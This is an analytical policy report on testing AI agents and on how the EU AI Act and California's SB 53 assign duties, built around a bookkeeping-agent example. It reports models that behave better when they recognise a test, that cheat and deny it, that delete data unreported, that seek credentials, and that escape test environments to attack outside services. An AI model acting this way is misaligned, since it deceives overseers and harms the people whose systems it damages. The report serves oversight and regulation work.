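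A small experiment from November supports the worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. But Fable 5.2 also did unusually well on the researcher's other tests of this kind, and then cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed scorer. Its good scores on obvious traps may therefore have overstated its honesty elsewhere.

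In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, and naming the right objective had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. These findings depend heavily on how well the researchers matched the tests to real use, which is difficult.

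Anthropic's simulations suggest one reason a model might behave worse in a test than in real use. Whenever Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in the retrieval task, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as a simulation, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but assumed that the people were bots or actors. A model may behave better if it concludes that someone is grading its conduct, but worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Both would count as evaluation awareness, so a deployer can't correct for it by assuming that a model will always behave somewhat worse in real use than in the trial.

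Measurements of evaluation awareness are still unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that model rankings could change depending on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use. It also found that a question that detected awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

The wholesaler has a modest advantage over professional testers because it can use last year's real invoices, including their misspelt names and late credit notes. These are probably less likely than invented invoices to make a model suspect a test, though an agent that inspects its tools might still notice that the bank connection is a dummy. The wholesaler can also compare the trial with the agent's first weeks of live work, when a clerk still approves every payment.

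### Choosing a better model

A buyer can choose between two models without knowing exactly how often each one fails. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that can help with this choice. One of its measures is how often 20 models, acting as agents, cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

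*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and, at the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This resembles what happened at PocketOS and is relevant to anyone who gives an agent access to a database.

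Differences this large are easy to confirm. If the same rates held on the wholesaler's own tasks, ten runs with each model would nearly always be enough to tell a model that cheats 0.8% of the time from one that cheats 62.8% of the time. Small differences take far more runs to confirm. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and a tester would need about 16,000 runs of each model to have a good chance of confirming that it cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer can reasonably use the tracker to avoid the models at the bottom, but should not rely much on the order at the top.

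It is less certain how well these scores predict serious failures. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. Anthropic's simulations offer some support. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This result comes from one specially trained model in one simplified scenario. It is a reason to distrust a model with a high cheating rate, but it does not show that a model with a low rate is safe.

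System cards, in which providers describe a model and their tests of it, can also help with the choice. Anthropic's earlier cards had reported milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness that appeared in the 2026 incidents. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's processes to look for user credentials. Reading that would have given a deployer good reason to keep passwords out of such an agent's reach. But the deployer would not have learned how severe the problem could become, because Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed it. System cards are also written by providers about their own products.

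Outside evaluators can get more information about a model than any customer can. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the incidents gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period in which the incidents occurred, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. A furniture wholesaler could not negotiate such an agreement, but it can read what evaluators publish. However, those results describe the model in the evaluator's set-up, without the wholesaler's tools and permissions.

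### Testing the situations that cause trouble

The wholesaler would learn much more from its own trials if, instead of choosing invoices at random, it included some that the agent cannot process as intended. Several of the 2026 failures occurred when an agent faced a task that it could not complete as intended. OpenAI's ExploitGym test was one example, and in some of Anthropic's tests a misconfiguration had put the targets out of reach. A mistake also made one of AISI's cybersecurity tests impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

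This suggests testing the bookkeeping agent on jobs that it cannot finish honestly. The wholesaler could give it an expired bank login, an invoice with no matching order, or books that will not balance, and see whether it stops and asks. Suppose the login expires in one run out of 1,000, and the agent then does something it shouldn't one time in 20. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so random testing would need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If the tester makes the login expire every time, 59 runs give the same chance.

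The tester should judge these runs by what the agent did, not by what it says afterwards. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of AISI tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detected as a minimum, since its monitor may have missed some. The wholesaler has an advantage here because it can check the agent's payments against the bank's records.

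But targeted testing finds only the problems someone thought to look for. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain. Anthropic overlooked this dangerous combination of circumstances despite having full access to its own model, so the wholesaler could surely overlook one too.

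Verifying that an agent is safe would mean showing that it won't do serious harm in any situation it is likely to meet, including those that nobody has tried. Neither a high place in Gray Swan's ranking nor 1,000 invoices handled without a problem can show that. Such results can justify buying one product instead of another, or letting the agent post entries unsupervised, but they are a much weaker reason to give it a bank login with no payment limit.

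## What does the EU AI Act require of each party?

The wholesaler can learn only some of what it needs to know about its agent from trials, so it also has to rely on what other companies do and disclose. The EU AI Act makes some of these actions and disclosures compulsory. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Following the approach of product-safety law, it requires a company to check its product before selling it, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, so an agent built on such a model can fall under two sets of rules.

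### One agent, two sets of rules

The first set of duties concerns the model. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, and providers of systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have more. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that a company knows whether its model has crossed the main threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Suppose the wholesaler operates in the EU and its bookkeeping agent runs on a systemic-risk model.

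The second set applies to the finished AI system, and its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or access to essential services. Bookkeeping is not on the list, so a bookkeeping agent with a login to a company's bank account can fall outside the strictest rules. The classification depends on the system's intended use rather than on what it can access, which Gardhouse and colleagues see as a basic flaw. An agent's danger depends largely on its tools, permissions and surroundings, so a company can increase the danger without taking on any further duties.

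Suppose the wholesaler lets sole traders pay for furniture in instalments, and the software company adds a feature that decides who gets credit. The agent is now high-risk, because assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list of high-risk uses. The model provider, the software company and the wholesaler all have duties.

Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

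The two sets of rules also start at different times. Model providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas, including the credit feature, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Until December 2027, no authority can enforce the high-risk rules against the software company or the wholesaler.

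### The model provider

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

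None of those four duties mentions loss of control. The term comes from the Code of Practice, published in July 2025 by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused. A company that does not sign still has to meet Article 55 another way. It can also expect more questions, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

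The Code sets out a cycle that a company repeats during the model's life:

1. **Identify.** The company looks for systemic risks that its model's capabilities could cause. Whatever it finds, it must also assess four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot skip loss of control because its managers consider the idea far-fetched.
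2. **Evaluate.** The company tests what the model can do in practice, including as an agent that uses tools over a long task. It works through scenarios, estimates the possible harm, brings in independent evaluators and takes account of incident reports and feedback from users.
3. **Accept or refuse.** The company compares the result with criteria that include a series of risk tiers. It has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, its safeguards may fail, and the model's capabilities may improve.
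4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so, the company must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again. Possible safeguards range from filtering the training data to releasing the model in stages.

The company documents the cycle in two papers for the AI Office. One describes its general approach to safety, and the other reports the results for a particular model. The company must normally submit the results by the time the model goes on the market, but it can have up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith.

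An appendix to the Code lists propensities as a source of risk, separately from capabilities and from "affordances", such as the model's access to tools and the amount of human oversight. Its examples of propensities include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. Capabilities, propensities and affordances correspond closely to the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

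Propensities count for less than capabilities when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must define its risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. One practical reason is that capabilities are easier to measure, whereas a model's propensities can look very different between tests, as those of Claude Mythos 5 did. But two equally capable models can fall in the same tier even if one has a known habit of using credentials it was never given. The company then has to decide how much that habit matters.

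Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code fairly thorough on evaluation but weaker on mitigation. Its safeguards work better for a model that responds badly to a single request than for an agent that drifts into a harmful strategy during a long task. The Code mentions making a model's reasoning easier for people to follow, but does not discuss oversight protocols or emergency stops for agents. It usually leaves companies to choose and justify the measures they consider "appropriate". OpenAI had signed the Code but still ran the July test without the monitoring it used on many of its other internal agents.

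### The system provider

The software company's main duties come from Articles 9 and 14, which apply because of the credit feature. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The process covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. The company can't retrain the model, so Article 9 does not make it responsible for the model's propensities themselves.

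Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 9 also leaves out much of what goes wrong with agents, because a company cannot design against behaviour it did not foresee. This is true of some failures, but a company can often guard against behaviour without predicting it. At PocketOS, an agent responded to a failed login by deleting a storage volume. To guard against that, it was enough to foresee that a credential allowed deletion. Limiting what an agent can access also limits the damage from unforeseen behaviour, and Article 9 can reasonably require companies to set such limits.

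Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. For example, the software company might show the wholesaler's staff the reasons for each credit decision and hold every refusal until someone approves it.

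A stop button is of little use against an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 depends on people being able to follow an agent's actions as they happen and halt or undo them. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted which events should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. They add that close oversight reduces the benefit of using an agent. For fast agents, the only realistic way to satisfy Article 14 is to require human approval before an action takes effect, at least for irreversible actions. The article's general requirement of effective oversight is broad enough to cover prior approval, although its list of required abilities focuses on monitoring and intervening.

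Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be robust, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans. This duty deals mainly with technical faults, so an agent that pursues the wrong goal without malfunctioning is at best a borderline case.

The software company usually judges for itself whether it has met these requirements, though a few cases involve outside assessors. No authority approves the product before it goes on sale.

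### The deployer

Article 26 requires the wholesaler to use and monitor the high-risk agent according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The wholesaler must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the agent poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) adds that deployers must report serious incidents to both the provider and the authorities. Because the agent assesses credit, Article 27 also requires the wholesaler, before first use, to assess how the agent might affect people's fundamental rights and to set out what the wholesaler will do if something goes wrong.

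These duties cover only some of what the wholesaler controls. The wholesaler decides which accounts the agent can enter and whether to keep a separate copy of its own records, but Article 26 does not require it to restrict the agent's access or keep backups unless the instructions do. The duty to suspend use may also not apply if the agent wipes the wholesaler's sales records, because that control failure does not obviously endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

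### Must the deployer carry out the oversight measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act leaves a gap between Articles 14 and 26, because providers have to specify oversight measures that deployers don't have to implement. A system provider may meet part of its duty by specifying measures for the deployer. The deployer has to follow the instructions for use, but they think this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. They describe the deployer's monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspending use when a risk appears. The deployer's only explicit human oversight duty is to appoint competent people.

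Other lawyers read Article 26 more strictly. Teichmann, for example, writes that deployers must ensure proper human oversight and the ability to intervene, because they control the setting in which the system operates. He makes this claim in a summary of the Act without addressing the objection, so it shows only that the question is unsettled.

The Act gives deployers less freedom than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the oversight measures that Article 14 requires. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows those instructions. Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated, which implies that it must implement them. So if the software company's instructions require a person to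 approve every refusal of credit, and the wholesaler lets refusals go out unchecked, the wholesaler has probably breached Article 26.

The argument holds in a narrower form, because the wholesaler's duties depend heavily on the instructions the software company writes. An instruction to "supervise the agent appropriately" would require little more than appointing a trained clerk to check on it occasionally. The software company has a commercial reason to write vaguely, since each check it prescribes reduces the time its product saves. Article 14 should discourage this, because instructions too vague to make oversight effective would put the software company in breach. But the company would be judging its own instructions, and it doesn't know how the wholesaler's office works. No court can settle whether such instructions are too vague until the high-risk duties apply.

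### What each party must tell the next

Most of these duties depend on information from further up the supply chain. Under Article 53(1)(b), the model provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, which covers the tasks the model is for, its acceptable uses, the technical means of building it into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't include the model's propensities or the results of safety tests, so a model provider could complete every item without mentioning that its model tends to search files for credentials.

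The more general wording of Article 53 may fill this gap. Such a habit is a limitation in the ordinary sense, and the software company needs to know about it to manage risks under Article 9. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 53 could require this disclosure in principle, but they consider it too vague to rely on. A provider might report good results on a wide range of tasks and add a few general caveats, and the software company would have few ways to demand more. It can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for such companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

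Article 13 requires the software company to give the wholesaler instructions that describe the system's limits, its expected accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the oversight measures. This duty applies only to high-risk systems. Article 53(1)(b) gives rights only to companies that build systems. If the agent did only bookkeeping, neither article would entitle the wholesaler to learn anything about how the model behaves. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contract and whatever the provider chose to publish.

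A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the software company sells an agent only for bookkeeping, and the furniture wholesaler decides on its own to use it to assess sole traders for credit. This new purpose makes the system high-risk, so under Article 25 the wholesaler takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to run a risk management process and design oversight for software it did not write.

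The software company would normally have to help. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces the original wording, which required the first provider to supply "the necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access". The Digital Omnibus made this more specific. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the first provider must now provide technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access, including for testing. A company in the wholesaler's position needs to know those failure modes.

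But the amended article still exempts the first provider from the duty to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not adapt its system for high-risk use. Most software companies have good reason to include such a statement, since it also spares them the high-risk duties. The Commission's draft guidelines would limit reliance on the statement when a general-purpose product's own marketing contradicts it. The exception is fair enough to an honest seller of bookkeeping software, which never offered a credit tool. But it is awkward for safety, because a wholesaler that ignores the restriction takes on the most demanding duties in the chain with the weakest claim to the information it needs to fulfil them.

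Article 25 also leaves out many model providers. Its duty to help applies to whoever first supplied the *system*, so a company that supplies only the model inside it remains under Article 53, which is less specific.

Companies that make tools for agents have fewer duties still. A bank does not become a model provider or a system provider merely by offering an interface that lets an agent make payments. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components on what information and technical help they will give. The AI Office may draft model terms for these agreements, but nobody has to use them. These rules would not have obliged Railway, which stored PocketOS's data, to delay deletions.

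### Enforcement and the 2026 information requests

National market surveillance authorities will normally supervise the software company and the wholesaler, while the AI Office supervises the model provider. The Digital Omnibus changed the Act so that the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent if one company supplied them. When different companies supply them, an authority investigating a failure may have to get part of the evidence from a company that another authority supervises.

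The AI Office can demand documents from a model provider, evaluate the model and require changes. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is small for this task, with about 125 employees in late 2025, many of them working on other subjects.

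On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, Mätzler reports. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests concerned security, testing by outsiders and the monitoring of models in use. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

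In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had attacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

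### Does the Act cover testing before release?

A disputed exemption complicates the investigation. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all happened during tests. If the exemption covers them, the duty to assess loss of control did not apply to the tests in which models escaped.

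The European Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties, including those on loss of control, apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it lists development, alongside sale and use, as a source of systemic risk. Providers must also notify the AI Office when they expect a model still in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold, which would make little sense if nothing in the Act applied before release. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, though recitals only guide interpretation and aren't binding on their own.

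The opposing view starts from the structure of the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that lawyers disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Some of the lawyers whose views Constantin reports consider testing outside the Act's scope. They too can cite a recital, since Recital 25 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes product-oriented testing before release.

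Another argument for applying the Act is that a company puts a model into service by using it internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four such arguments and the objections to them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that never leave a company. The argument is strongest for a model that the company's engineers use every day to write code. It is weaker for a model under test, because putting a system into service means using it for its intended purpose for the first time.

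The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as planned, temporary testing outside the laboratory with the authorities' prior approval. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment. It would be odd if a poorly contained laboratory test became real-world testing when the agents got out, although a regulator would have good reason to argue that it did.

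The Commission has the better case when the company goes on to release the model. Its case is weakest when the model was never meant for release, as with the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. The exemption could therefore apply to one model in an incident and not to another.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required it to do so but may not require companies to report similar incidents in future. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry.

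Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its strongest remedies are poorly suited to these cases. It cannot withdraw or recall a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify the safeguards they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved the problem.

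### Whose duties name loss of control

The Code requires providers of systemic-risk models who sign it to assess the risk of loss of control every time. No other party has a duty that mentions this risk by name. Providers who haven't signed must assess "systemic risks", which the Commission considers to include loss of control. They would struggle to argue otherwise, but they have more room to do so than signatories.

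| Party | Main duties | When they apply | Loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a systemic-risk model | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model, inform companies that build on it | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, in the Code; the Act refers only to systemic risks |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, design for human oversight, write instructions | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
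| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor, suspend use if a risk appears | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| Provider or deployer of an ordinary bookkeeping agent | None of the high-risk duties above | – | No |
| Supplier of tools or data storage | Written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, if its product is part of that system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

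The software company and the wholesaler have general oversight duties that would help to prevent some control failures. For example, a person who approves each credit refusal will stop a misaligned agent as well as a mistaken one. The larger gap is that these duties apply only while the system is classed as high-risk. If the wholesaler drops the credit feature, they no longer apply, even though the agent can still access the bank account.

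## What does California's SB 53 require, and of whom?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies only to companies that train very large models. They must disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and the largest must also follow the plans they publish. If the furniture wholesaler were in California, it would have no duties under the law, whether or not it kept the credit feature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).

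### Which companies the Act covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a provider can face extra duties in Europe for a model that creates none in California. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, which matters most to companies that hold the weights and can alter them.

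A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In the bookkeeping case, only the model provider could meet either definition, because neither the software company nor the wholesaler trains the model.

The Act uses "deploy" differently from the EU. In California it means making a model available to others, so the model provider deploys the model and the wholesaler uses it. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it.

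### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by the size of the harm and the way it comes about. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

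- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the amount of harm and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both. An agent that permanently escaped all control and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore fall outside the definition.

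The words "or user" widen the definition. If the bookkeeping agent locked the wholesaler out of its own accounts while the model provider could still cut off the model, the agent would have evaded its user's control but not its developer's, which is enough for the third kind of conduct. A large frontier developer therefore has to consider what its model might do when a customer uses it. The wording gives the wholesaler no duty, because the definition covers only risks from a developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a model.

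A bookkeeping agent could hardly cost one furniture business $1 billion, but the same fault could cost 25,000 businesses $50,000 each, for a total of $1.25 billion. In July 2025, the bill still counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, according to a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The final Act counts only harm from a single incident, so the developer could argue that the fault had caused 25,000 separate, smaller incidents.

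### The duties

The table shows what the Act requires of each kind of developer. System providers and deployers do not appear in it because the Act gives them no duties.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report when releasing a model | Basic facts, including intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
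| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Truthfulness | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish them | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
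| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choosing mitigations, protecting unreleased weights and using outside assessors. The one closest to loss of control is the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must therefore cover models that the company never releases, while the transparency report is due only when a model is released. Lawyers still disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers unreleased models.

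The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and can sue if the company retaliates. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover outside testers.

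An internal reporting channel might have helped at OpenAI, where leaders did not hear in time what one team had seen in late May. But the law requires a company to share reports from the channel with its officers and directors only once a quarter, so a report made in late May could have reached them after the attack on Hugging Face.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under this section. For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of revenue, far below the EU's maximum of 3% or more.

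### Disclosure without a safety standard

SB 53 lets developers decide what level of safety is sufficient. The Assembly committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

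California came close to adopting a stricter law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 only require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the Act as signed does not include this requirement.

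The duty to follow the framework still matters because it lets the state enforce a company's public promises. If a company writes that it monitors every agent in its internal tests and then leaves some unmonitored, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But each promise a company adds is another it can be penalized for breaking. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

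Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The Act makes such cuts visible and requires companies to explain them, which may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it does not prohibit the cuts.

### What a business gets if it rents the model

SB 53 does not require a business that runs an agent on a hosted frontier model to limit the agent's permissions, monitor it or report its failures. Like any member of the public, the business may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

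Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with Colorado's AI Act, which covers both the development and use of high-risk systems. The law firm adds that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm, but it applies to lawsuits after the harm has occurred.

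SB 53 does give the wholesaler some information that the EU's Article 53 does not guarantee. The transparency report is public, so anyone can read the model's intended uses, the general restrictions on it and, for a large developer, a summary of its risk assessments. These summaries concern catastrophes, so they might not mention a model's tendency to search files for credentials. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details.

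Incident reports are even less useful to the wholesaler because they are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will produce annual summaries from January 2027, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so a customer could not tell from them whether its model had been involved.

### Why the duties stop at the developer

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. The Assembly committee's September analysis quotes it at length. The report's main argument is that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". It compares them with tobacco companies, whose internal research could have informed policy much earlier if the public had been able to see it. Disclosure would also help other companies in the supply chain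 decide what precautions to take.

A second argument is that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around oversight, so the report recommends scrutinizing internal testing as well as finished products. The July breach strongly supports this argument, because the agents did their damage before release, when no outside customer could have intervened.

The experts recommended mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for downstream users, to gather as much evidence as possible. Legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

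These are good reasons to make developers disclose what they know, but weaker reasons to give deployers no duties at all, since the wholesaler can close accounts that the developer has never heard of. At PocketOS, companies that SB 53 does not cover controlled several of the precautions that would have saved the database. The law omits them because its purpose is to inform the state about frontier models, not because of any finding that deployers are powerless.

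In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. SB 53 does not take this into account either. It addresses the complaint about burdens on developers mainly by requiring less of them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that SB 53 overlooked how often other companies adapt a developer's model in ways that could increase the risk. They wanted the bill to state that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model. This change would have narrowed the developer's duties without assigning any to the company that modified the model.

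The objection to the revenue threshold was stronger. Small companies can build powerful models, and the expert report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators nevertheless raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A small company with a very capable model therefore has to publish basic facts and report incidents, but does not need a safety framework.

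### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that it was arguably not reportable. Their analysis, which the Institute for Law and AI published, goes through the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
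2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

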